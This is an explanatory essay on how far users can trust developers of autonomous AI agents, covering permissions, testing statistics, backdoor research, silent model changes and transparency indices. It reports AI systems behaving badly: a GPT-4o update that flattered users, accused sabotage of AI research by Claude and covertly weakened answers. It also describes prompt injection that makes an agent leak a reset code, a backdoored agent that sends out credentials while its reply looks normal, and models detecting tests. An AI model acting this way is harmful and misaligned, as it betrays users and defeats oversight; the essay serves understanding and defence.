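# Trusting the Developers of Autonomous AI Agents: What They Disclose, What They Withhold and What Can Be Checked

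## What does a user take on trust when an AI agent acts for them?

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal a person gives it, using tools such as a web browser or an email account to carry out several steps with limited human involvement. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Of these, 24 had launched or gained major agent features during 2024 and 2025. The 30 were made up of 12 chat applications with tools, 5 agents that operated a browser or a whole device for the user, and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents for work such as sales and customer support.

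An agent's developer is the organisation that builds and offers it. A user gives the agent access to accounts, files and money, but the developer holds most of the facts that determine how the agent behaves. The user can observe some of these facts, read others in what the developer publishes, and takes the rest on trust.

### The parts of an agent

An agent is built around a model, a program trained on very large amounts of text and other data that takes in text or images and produces text. The model cannot open an email or press a button by itself, so the software around it, called the scaffold, does that. The scaffold passes the user's request to the model, runs any commands in the model's output, such as "open this page", and feeds the results back to the model for the next step. This loop repeats until the task is finished or the scaffold pauses for the user's input.

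The scaffold also adds instructions that the user never typed. Developers write these instructions, usually called a system prompt, and the model receives them before every request. They cover matters such as which tools to prefer and when to ask for confirmation. Many agents also store facts from earlier conversations in a memory. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, one of the company's business agents can draw on instructions, attached files, memory, connected apps, schedules and triggers, and documents that the agent produced earlier. Outsiders can rarely read the software that connects these parts. Staufer and colleagues classed 23 of the 30 agents they examined as fully closed source.

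Permissions are the last part, and users can easily misread them. One kind determines what the agent can reach, such as a whole Gmail account, and another determines when the agent must ask before using that access. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* warns that changing the second kind does not change the first. A user who switches an email app to "Always ask" will see more prompts, but the agent can still reach the same mailbox until the user disconnects the app.

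### One task, from email to payment

Suppose a user of ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent product, types, "Find the dates of the Lisbon meeting in my email and book me a flight under $400."

The user sees that sentence, but the model receives it together with the developer's instructions and whatever the scaffold adds from memory. The software then chooses a route, which may be a connected app or what OpenAI calls the cloud browser, a web browser running on a remote computer. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says the user does not have to select the browser, because ChatGPT chooses when to use it. The user can see which route ChatGPT took, but OpenAI does not disclose the rule behind the choice.

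The agent next searches the user's mailbox. Under "Always ask", it first shows a card describing the app and the proposed action. Under "Allow read actions", it reads the messages without showing a card. The user then sees the meeting dates but may not see which other messages the search found. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can also use what it finds in an app to inform its web searches and, if memory is on, may keep relevant details for later.

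The agent now looks for flights. By default it asks before opening a new website, and the user can follow its progress in the conversation. The user sees the fares the agent presents, but would have to repeat the search by hand to learn which fares it passed over.

When the airline's site requires a login, ChatGPT pauses and shows a sign-in form. A second model first checks the request for signs of phishing, and the user can inspect the website's address. OpenAI says that the password goes directly to the remote browser, that the model cannot see it and that ChatGPT does not store it. But the session stays open for future tasks until it expires or the user clears it, and Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* points out that the session is on a computer at OpenAI.

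OpenAI has designed ChatGPT to ask the user for confirmation before paying or taking any other action that is hard to reverse or creates a financial commitment. The user sees the request, but only OpenAI can see how the software decides which actions need one, apart from the examples it gives, which include purchases and sending email. For asset trades made through ChatGPT, OpenAI cautions that a success message does not establish that the provider completed the transaction, and tells users to check the provider's own receipt. The same advice applies to a message confirming an airline booking.

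The task also leaves records. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes those kept by an earlier product, which the company has since withdrawn. Screenshots of the agent's browser stayed in the conversation history until the user deleted them. Authorised staff and contractors could view them for purposes such as investigating abuse and, unless the user had opted out, improving the model. Companies that bought the product got compliance logs of the conversations, but the logs left out individual agent actions, such as use of the virtual computer. An employer could not have used those logs to trace the clicks that led to a wrong booking.

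### Four things taken on trust

The user in this example first assumes that the agent is competent, and so will read the dates correctly and not book the wrong airport. Competence is the easiest to judge of the things the user takes on trust, because the user sees the result, though sometimes only after the money is spent. AARP, the American organisation for older people, recalls that Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, "went rogue" in its early days and spent $31 on a dozen eggs for the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler.

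The user also assumes that the developer describes the agent truthfully. Ordinary use can confirm some descriptions. For instance, MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that the browser does ask before visiting websites by default and does save cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in. But a user cannot tell from booking flights whether the model can see a password. Descriptions can also be false by mistake. OpenAI's page on the withdrawn ChatGPT agent says at the top that the product is no longer available, but a few lines later it lists the plans on which agent mode is "currently available". That mistake is harmless, but a similar one about who can read screenshots could lead users to expose private information.

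Third, the user assumes that the agent serves them and not some other interest of the developer. OpenAI, for example, may train its models on information from connected apps if a customer on a free or personal plan has left the setting "Improve the model for everyone" on. It does not do so by default for business customers. OpenAI discloses this interest, and the user can switch the setting off. A hidden interest would be harder to deal with. If a developer took commission from one booking site and wrote its system prompt to favour that site, a user shown a $390 fare could not tell whether it was the best one available or the one that earned the developer a commission.

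Finally, the user assumes that their data and credentials are safe, but the threat may come from someone other than the developer. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider plants instructions in material the agent will read, hoping the model will follow them. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks an agent to find a restaurant by checking their calendar and recent emails. A malicious comment on a web page contains instructions to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to the attacker's site. OpenAI says its safeguards do not remove every risk. Staufer and colleagues report that during 2025 security researchers found several such weaknesses in Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, including attacks that extracted data from connected services.

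Evidence for one of these assumptions gives little support to the others. A developer can be honest and still sell an agent that often books the wrong day. An agent that makes every booking correctly can still leak the contents of a mailbox, so a buyer who asks only whether the agent works is asking only about its competence.

### Why an agent asks for more trust than a chatbot

When a chatbot only answers questions, a person decides whether to act on its output. If it gives the wrong fare, the user can notice before paying. An agent may act before the user reviews its work, and the user may never review it. Staufer and colleagues make a similar distinction, noting that chatbots often cause harm when people act on what they produce, while agents can cause it directly.

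Approval prompts restore some of that review, though how much varies by developer. In *Safety and approvals*, the French developer Mistral describes an agent that stops before any step that creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes something in an outside system. Among the agents that Staufer and colleagues studied, three that work through typed commands asked for approval before sensitive operations such as editing files, while four browser agents asked only at high-risk points such as logging in and paying. At the end of 2025, Comet gave users no way to take part in a task once it was running. Some business agents start with nobody present, when a new email arrives or a database entry changes. ChatGPT Work now also offers tasks triggered by an incoming Gmail message, though those tasks pause if an action needs approval.

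Confirmation prompts have two weaknesses as a safeguard. First, answering them takes some of the time the agent was supposed to save, so users have a reason to choose looser settings. At the loosest, "Allow all actions", supported actions run without further questions. Second, the user approves a description of the action written by the developer's own software. OpenAI's arrangement for asset trades avoids the second weakness. The financial provider runs the confirmation step and the user must confirm each trade separately, so a second company shows the user what is about to happen. For a flight booking, the user has only ChatGPT's question in the chat to rely on.

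### The chain of suppliers

Most agent developers, unlike the single company described so far, make the scaffold but rent the model from another company, the model developer. OpenAI makes both. Nearly all the agents in the index rely on three model families. A third company, the cloud host, may own the computers everything runs on. The agent also uses services that none of these companies controls, such as those of the mailbox provider and the airline.

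Each company in the chain can fail the user in a different way. The agent's builder writes the hidden instructions and sets the permissions. The model developer determines how readily the model follows an instruction planted in a web page, and it may receive the text of the user's emails as part of each request. The cloud host may fail to protect the data and software on its machines. A connected app handles the data it receives under its own terms and privacy policy. A user with good reason to trust the model developer could still lose money because a small builder let the agent pay without the user's approval.

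Breeze, the agent builder of the business software company HubSpot, shows how little each company involved in an agent can know about the others' work. Breeze runs only on OpenAI's models and selects among them automatically. HubSpot's customers then configure the agents for their own purposes. Staufer and colleagues observe that the platform cannot anticipate every setting in which customers will use an agent, and that customers cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. They warn regulators and buyers against being falsely reassured by documents that cover only the model, because much of the behavior that matters for safety arises from the planning, tools and memory built around it. When something goes wrong, no single company is clearly responsible.

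A company that controls both the model and the scaffold can coordinate its safeguards across the two. But its customers then depend on one company for more, and that company still has limited control over the websites and outside tools its agent uses.

### Relying on a product and trusting an organisation

Philosophers commonly distinguish trust from reliance. People rely on a lift when they step into it expecting it to work, and they can do so without any opinion of its manufacturer. When people trust an organisation, they count on it to take proper account of their interests when they cannot watch it. If it breaks a promise they feel betrayed, rather than annoyed as they would be if a lift broke down.

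Reliance may be enough when it comes to an agent's competence. If an agent has made twenty correct bookings, the user has a decent reason to expect the next one to be correct, as long as the developer has not changed the model or the instructions without notice. But those bookings provide almost no evidence about things the ticket doesn't show, such as who read the screenshots or why the agent chose one airline over the others. For those, the user must either trust the organisation or get evidence from somewhere else.

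Few Americans report that kind of trust. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults between 17 and 23 February 2026, with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points. It asked how confident people were that American companies would build and use AI responsibly, and that the US government would regulate its use effectively.

| Answer | Companies, Feb 2026 | Companies, Aug 2024 | Government, Feb 2026 |
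|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Quite a bit | 6% | 6% | 4% |
| Some | 25% | 24% | 20% |
| Not too much | 38% | 39% | 41% |
| None | 21% | 20% | 26% |
| Not sure | 6% | 8% | 7% |

59% had little or no confidence in the companies and 8% had a good deal, almost the same as in 2024. Respondents had slightly less confidence in the government. Yet 49% said in the same survey that they use AI chatbots, so some users must have little or no confidence in the companies. Among those who don't use chatbots, 54% gave concern about their personal information as a major reason for not using them, and 45% gave distrust of the chatbots' accuracy.

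These answers are limited evidence of what people think about agents. When Pew asked respondents for the first type of AI that came to mind, chatbots led with 29%, and fewer than one in 200 people named agents. The confidence question also covers companies that only use AI, as well as those that build it.

A narrower question produced a similar result. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of Americans had not much trust or none in the leaders of AI companies, and 24% had some or a lot. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that the poll reached 1,202 adults in late September, after a summer of security incidents involving AI agents. Because the wording differs from Pew's, the two polls cannot show whether trust fell during the year.

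People who express this sort of distrust are not always accusing the developer of lying. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) quotes the technology investor Gavin Baker on AI regulations proposed by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Baker thought Amodei was surely sincere, and added that the measures "would be good for his business over the long-term".

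## How much can a user find out by testing the agent?

A user who distrusts a developer can still give its agent tasks and count the mistakes. This is often the best evidence of competence a user can get, but a perfect score proves less than most people would expect.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent fails on a fixed share p of tasks, and its failures are independent of each other. The chance that it completes n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally rule out a failure rate if it would produce no failures in n tasks less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The approximation is good when n is above about 30.

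After 20 correct bookings, the limit is 3/20, or about one failure in seven. After 300 clean tasks it is 3/300, or one in 100, so a team that runs 200 tasks a day could still have about two failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 300 tasks cannot show that. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the team would need 30,000 clean tasks in a row, which is 150 days of its normal work.

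Whether one in 100 is good enough depends on how much harm a failure does. The team might put up with two bad meeting summaries a day, but not with two payments to the wrong account.

### Why the trials may not resemble later use

The 3/n limit holds only if the trials are a fair sample of the tasks the agent will do later. They rarely are, because users pick tasks whose answers they can check. Users also watch the agent more closely during trials than they will a month later. Later the agent encounters a mailbox with two Lisbon meetings in it, or a web page where an attacker has planted instructions. Attackers look for the cases that testing missed, so a failure rate measured on ordinary pages is a poor guide to the rate on hostile ones. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 calls the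 rates of this awareness significant.

Failures may not be independent either. In August 2025 Anthropic's systems sent some requests for its model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts, which made the answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that this affected about 0.8% of requests at first. If requests had been misrouted at random, a user who sent 100 would have had a 55% chance of having at least one misrouted. But after one request went to the wrong server, the user's follow-ups were likely to go there too, so one careful tester could have seen a run of poor answers while another saw none.

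Testers can also count only the failures they notice. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that researchers had trained to send out login credentials whenever the system date was in 2026. Its reply to the user was the same whether or not it sent them. A buyer would have found nothing wrong by testing the agent in December 2025, or by testing it a month later and reading only the replies.

### Reading the source code

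Even a user with the technical skills to look inside an agent may not be able to tell whether to trust it. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), the computer scientist Ken Thompson explained why such inspection can fail even for ordinary software. People write programs as source code, and another program, the compiler, translates it into the instructions a machine runs. Thompson described a compiler with two hidden additions, one that inserted a secret way in when it translated the program that checks passwords, and another that inserted both additions again when it translated a fresh copy of the compiler. Thompson could then delete every trace from the source code, and the compiler would keep reproducing the flaw.

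A reader could study every line of both programs' source code without finding the attack. Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes Thompson's conclusion: "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Thompson added that the same attack would work through other programs that handle programs, or through low-level code in the hardware, where it would be even harder to find.

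Programmers can check a suspect compiler by translating its source with a second, unrelated compiler, using the result to translate the same source again, and comparing the output with the suspect copy. This works because translation takes little computing power and, with care, gives the same output every time. An agent's behaviour depends mostly on its model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. To repeat the comparison for a model, an inspector would need the training data, the training code and enough computing power to train it again. Published scaffold code is still useful because it shows the hidden instructions and the rules for asking permission, but it does not show how the model will respond to them.

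### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved a stricter limit in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a program that approves or refuses loans. The bank can check the program's accuracy on applications it has held back from training. But the company could have built in a way to get any application approved by changing a few digits of the amount requested, and could sell that secret to applicants. The bank's check would almost never include such an application by chance.

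Formally, a backdoor consists of two algorithms. The first trains a model and produces a secret key. The second uses the key to change any input slightly so that the model gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell this model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem, which excludes methods such as trying every possible key.

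Goldwasser and colleagues proved separate results for inspectors with different access.

| | Black-box access | White-box access |
|---|---|---|
| What the inspector has | Answers to any inputs it chooses | The weights, the architecture and the training data |
| Models the proof covers | Any classifier, meaning a program that sorts inputs into categories | Two simple kinds: random Fourier features, and networks with a single hidden layer |
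| What must be true | Secure digital signatures exist | Certain problems, about high-dimensional grids or about patterns hidden in random data, are too hard for any efficient algorithm |
| What the inspector cannot do | Find even one input on which the altered and original models differ | Tell the altered model from a clean one |

The assumption about digital signatures is mild, since web browsers rely on such signatures to check that a site is genuine. The white-box proof rests on less familiar assumptions, but it allows the dishonest trainer to tamper only with the random numbers that start the process. The trainer otherwise runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data.

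If the assumptions hold, nobody can build an efficient test that works on every classifier and shows from its answers alone whether it has a backdoor. Access to the weights would not help for the two simple kinds of model. An agent also classifies, for instance when it decides whether a payment needs the user's approval, so no number of test bookings could rule out a backdoor that a skilled developer wanted to hide. But the theorem is not evidence that any agent on sale contains one, and the part about access to the weights does not cover large language models.

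Goldwasser and colleagues also considered ways to neutralize a backdoor without finding it. They showed that the signature-based kind can survive further training by the customer. Adding random noise to each input works only if the customer knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. A mathematical proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure would help, if someone trustworthy supplied the random numbers. Such a proof would be much harder to apply when the customer also pays the trainer to decide how to train the model, as an agent's users in effect do.

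Some later work shows that users can detect less than previously known, and some shows they can detect more. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extended white-box undetectability, where a backdoor can't be detected even with full access to the model, to neural networks deliberately scrambled to hide how they work. It also outlined similar schemes for language models.

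In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved that if an attacker can install a backdoor solely by choosing the labels on some of a model's training examples, a defender can learn the rule that triggers it. Such an attacker might, for instance, pair requests that contain a hidden trigger with a harmful response. The defender needs the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used. Because training has to learn the trigger rule from the attacker's examples, the defender can learn it by running the same procedure. If no efficient procedure can learn the rule, the attacker cannot install the backdoor. In tests on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and kept the defender from reconstructing the rule.

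The defender still needs examples of the trigger, which may be the hardest thing to get. The proof also does not cover backdoors planted through the random numbers or written directly into the weights, and whoever trains the model can use either method. It is therefore more useful to a developer worried about poisoned data than to a user worried that the developer planted a backdoor.

Practical detectors have had some success without such proofs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner caught 36 of 41 models with backdoors that trigger a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false alarm rate could still be about one in five. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, read the weights of two small models without running them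 and recovered part of the trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors. When an attacker trained eight models to evade the method, traces of the trigger remained in all of them, but the rule for picking it out no longer worked. Users of a closed agent cannot try either method, because they do not have the weights.

### Agents that change after the test

Even a thorough test covers the agent only as it was on the day it was tested. The developer can later change the model, the system prompt or the servers without renaming the product.

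On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well in the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in advance had liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company did not announce the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April and promised to announce even small changes in future. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model in May 2024.

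A change to the instructions can have as much effect as a change to the model. On 14 May 2025 someone altered the system prompt for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, on the social network X. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said the change was unauthorised and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the edit had got around the company's review process. xAI had given the same explanation for an incident that February (The Decoder, 2025). After the May incident, the company published Grok's system prompts. Users can now read them but can't see whether the published text is what the model receives.

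The misrouting at Anthropic was one of three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. The rate depended on the supplier, and for the same model on Amazon's cloud service it peaked at 0.18%. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting, and its privacy rules, which restrict engineers' access to conversations, slowed the investigation. The company says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, but outsiders had no direct way to check that.

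Claude Code had further trouble in 2026, while the model underneath stayed the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons before it answers. It explained this in a message inside the product, and reversed the change on 7 April.
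- On 26 March it released an update that was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept clearing it at every later turn, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short. One broader evaluation later showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

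The bug got past human and automated code review as well as several kinds of testing. In mid-April, before this account came out, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to answer its specific questions about the complaints on the record. The company later said that users who sent in feedback or posted reproducible examples had made it possible to find the faults. So users' tests can help uncover faults, although in this case it took many users, several weeks and the developer's cooperation.

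### Limits that a developer hides on purpose

These were mistakes or, in Grok's case, a breach of company policy, but in June 2026 Anthropic deliberately weakened some of its model's answers. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the newly released Claude Fable 5 would give worse help, without telling users, when it detected work on building cutting-edge AI models. For requests about biology or cybersecurity, users did see a notice that a less powerful model was answering. Anthropic had disclosed the hidden limits in the model's 319-page system card, in a passage that Willison (2026) preserved. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and the company said that enforcing the ban through safeguards would avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break it. After a backlash from researchers, Anthropic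 apologised, said it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and made the safeguard visible.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. If they had applied to requests at random, a tester would have needed about 10,000 requests for a 95% chance of encountering one. In practice, most users would never have encountered them, while someone building large models might have done so daily and mistaken each limited answer for an ordinary weak one. The public learned of the practice because Anthropic had disclosed it in writing.

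The episode also made later suspicions harder to settle. In November 2026 several software developers accused Claude of sabotaging their work, particularly on AI research. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) reported the company's denial. According to 虎嗅网's *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究* (2026), on a Chinese technology site, Anthropic attributed some of the behaviour to excessive caution on long tasks. Some of the accusers had questioned Claude and treated its admissions as proof. The software founder Drew Breunig objected that pressing a model for a confession proves nothing. A user named Xinya Du had measured a gap in Claude's performance, but after Du corrected the experiment, the gap shrank to 7%, too small to distinguish from chance. That result does not rule out sabotage, because a small experiment can easily miss a real but modest effect.

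Sometimes a developer announces the change but gives customers little time to retest. The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026), an anonymous blog post dated 10 September, says that from 14 September the Chinese developer DeepSeek would answer requests for its V4 Pro model with the cheaper V4.1 Flash. A company that had tested its agent on V4 Pro would have had four days to test it on Flash.

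### What users can do for themselves

The most direct precaution is to test the agent on tasks from the user's own work. These tasks should stay unpublished, because published ones can end up in a model's training data and inflate its scores. They should include the awkward cases that come up only a few times a year. The user should rerun the whole set regularly, since developers do not announce every change.

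A user who tests an agent on a small set of tasks will detect only large changes in its performance. If the agent's success rate fell from 80% to 77%, the user would need to run roughly 2,900 tasks before the change and another 2,900 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop by the usual statistical standards. Using the same tasks both times can reduce the number needed.

Private tests reduce how much a user has to trust the agent's competence. They can also expose some conflicts of interest. For example, a user who already knows the cheapest fare on a route can see whether the agent offers it. But private tests cannot show who reads the user's data, and they can check few of the developer's statements about its systems.

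Narrow permissions limit the damage from problems that testing missed. A user could give the agent a separate mailbox, forward only the messages about the Lisbon trip, and pay with a card that has a $400 limit. Both the mailbox and the card are easy to cancel. These limits reduce how much the user has to trust the developer with data and credentials, and they cap the cost of an incompetent booking. They don't show whether the developer describes the agent truthfully or whose interests the agent serves, since it could still choose a $390 fare for the commission. The user also can't take back anything the agent has already read.

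Users can also keep their own records, preferably from sources the developer does not control, such as bank statements, airline receipts and the mailbox provider's list of recent logins. If the agent runs on the user's own computer, the user can record its outgoing connections. The agent in *SilentCall* gave a harmless-looking reply but sent the credentials in a separate action, which a record of its tool use would have shown. With such records, users rely less on the developer's account of what the agent did. The records also help users assess competence and data safety because they reveal errors and leaks, though usually only afterwards. They do not show what happened to data once it reached the developer's machines, or why the agent preferred one airline to another.

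The most demanding option is to self-host an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download. The user's emails then need not go to a model developer or a cloud host, which removes much of the need to trust a developer's handling of data. The model stays the same until the user replaces it, so the results of a competence test in March still apply in June if the user hasn't changed the scaffold or settings. The user can also try the backdoor scanners.

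Self-hosting does not make the model more competent or show what happened during training. A hidden preference or backdoor comes with the weights, as it did in the open-weight agent in *SilentCall*. The user must still rely on the developer's description of the training data and methods, and some open-weight developers disclose very little. The user also becomes responsible for security and maintenance. Anthropic's three faults in 2025 were all in the systems that ran the models, not in the weights. A self-hosting user would have to find such faults alone, usually with far fewer engineers.

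## What do agent developers disclose, and why do they withhold the rest?

When users cannot check something themselves, such as whether a specialist has tried to hijack the agent, they usually depend on what the developer publishes. Two research projects have counted what developers disclose. The AI Agent Index covers agents, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index covers the companies that build the models inside them.

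### What developers publish about agents

Staufer and colleagues chose their 30 agents from 95 candidates. An agent qualified if it could pursue a broad goal in several steps with little supervision, was open to the public, and was either widely searched for or made by a large or influential company. For each agent they filled in 45 fields, from price and release date to memory, stop buttons and outside testing, for a total of 1,350 entries. They used only public material, and although they opened accounts to look at some of the products, they did not test how any agent behaved. A second researcher reviewed every entry, and each company had four weeks to correct its own entries. About a quarter of the companies replied, and only four sent substantive comments.

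Developers describe their products fairly fully but say much less about how safe they are. Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, including built-in limits on the agent's actions, the results of safety tests and known security incidents. Across the 30 agents, the researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%), compared with 92 of the other 1,110 entries (8%).

The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and nothing about outside testing for 23. Disclosure was worst among business agents, with 66% of their safety entries empty, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat applications. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI each had information in one. Others, such as HubSpot's Breeze, fell in between. HubSpot says a firm called PacketLabs tested Breeze's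 defences, but has not published the method or results.

These counts come from the latest version of the index, revised for a conference in June 2026, and differ from those in the first news reports. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, published on 20 February 2026, reported 198 empty entries out of 1,350, while the latest version has 227. The article also ranked browser agents slightly below business agents for safety disclosure, but the revision reverses that order. Neither this index nor the one on models appears to have had a 2026 edition by early December, so both describe the industry in 2025.

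An empty entry means the researchers found nothing public. The developer may have run good tests and kept the results private, or published them in a language other than English or Mandarin. In the field for known incidents, an empty entry may just mean nobody has reported an incident.

### Why a model's system card does not cover the agent

Only four of the 30 agents had system cards of their own: the withdrawn ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. According to the AI Agent Index website, 13 of the agents worked at the highest levels of autonomy, and developers published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only these four of the 13. The other developers relied on documents about the model, if they published anything. Leon Staufer told the University of Cambridge that many developers "tick the AI safety box" this way.

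A model's system card reports how the model behaved in its developer's tests, with the developer's instructions and tools. A builder who pays to use the model in an agent supplies different instructions, tools and permissions, which affect what happens when the model makes a mistake.

Suppose a system card reports that the model obeys instructions planted in a web page in 1% of test attacks. If an agent built on that model can only read pages and write summaries, a successful attack produces a strange summary. If the agent can also send email without asking, the attack could make it send a stranger the user's password reset code. An agent that met 100 such attacks would have a 63% chance of obeying at least one, if each had an independent 1% chance of success. The agent's actual rate may differ from 1%, because its builder's instructions may make the model more or less likely to obey text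 it finds online.

The scaffold can also make an agent safer than its model, for example by blocking payments to new recipients. A buyer needs tests of the finished agent to tell whether it is safer or less safe than the model. Staufer and colleagues therefore argue that evaluations should cover the tools an agent uses as well as what the model says in conversation.

### What model developers publish

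*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on the transparency of their main model. Its 100 yes-or-no questions covered the resources used to build the model (34 questions), the model itself (30) and its use after release (36). Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies then had a chance to respond, which raised their scores by about ten points on average.

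The mean score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three years. xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. The table gives the share of points awarded on some of the main subjects.

| Subject | Average of 13 | Anthropic | OpenAI | DeepSeek | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for products built on the model | 75% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
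| Rules on acceptable use | 69% | 100% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| The model's abilities | 40% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Risks | 32% | 60% | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| How the company obtained its training data | 31% | 25% | 8% | 17% | 100% |
| Training compute, hardware and energy | 26% | 0% | 0% | 44% | 100% |
| How people use the model | 25% | 60% | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| Size and make-up of the training data | 15% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 100% |

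Companies disclosed most about safeguards for products built on their models, and least about the size and make-up of their training data.

Companies that publish their models' weights can still withhold much else. DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download their models but scored only 32 and 26. Releasing the weights directly earns only one point. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

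### How much of the fall is real

The averages for 2024 and 2025 cover different companies and different questions. Nine companies appear in both years, and their scores fell by an average of five or six points, about a third of the drop in the overall average. Most of the rest comes from the change in companies. Five companies that had scored fairly well as a group in 2024 were absent in 2025, and the four newcomers averaged 21.5.

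The researchers also replaced 55 of the 100 questions and altered 36 more. Many became harder. For example, a company could once earn a point by loosely describing what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. A few became easier, such as one that now requires only the five largest sources of data. The harder questions might account for the whole fall among the nine companies, and they probably also lowered the newcomers' scores. We therefore can't tell from the totals whether companies really became less open.

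Some companies disclosed less in 2025 than in 2024. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing its training compute and the size of its training data, and OpenAI stopped naming the company whose computers it trained on. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), written by members of the index team, adds that Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model and that Google's report on Gemini 2.5 came late enough to draw questions from British lawmakers. Companies also became less willing to take part in the index. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier.

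Others became more open, with IBM gaining 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gaining 16. Meta lost 29 points and Mistral lost 37. Mistral's score fell partly because it switched from a main model with open weights in 2024 to one without them in 2025.

The index measures disclosure, so a high score does not show that the disclosures are true or that the model is safe. A developer that published alarming results from a sound test would earn the same point as one that published good results. Under the 2025 rules, a company can earn a point by saying that it lacks a figure and naming the supplier that has it. Outsiders have a lot of information to examine about IBM, which scored 95, and little about xAI, which scored 14, but this gap is not evidence that xAI's model is more dangerous than IBM's.

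### The turn to secrecy in 2023

Leading developers used to publish much more. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 reported that the model had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and gave its training data mix and training compute.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), about 100 pages long, described exam results, safety tests and a method for predicting a large model's performance from much smaller ones. But it gave no details of the model's architecture or size, the hardware, the training compute, the training method or how the company had assembled the data. The report cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as reasons. It also said OpenAI planned to give more details to outside parties who could advise on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

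Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that month that competition was a bigger reason than safety at the time, but that safety would matter more as models improved. In its report on PaLM 2 two months later, Google also withheld the model's size and architecture, both of which it had published for the previous version a year earlier.

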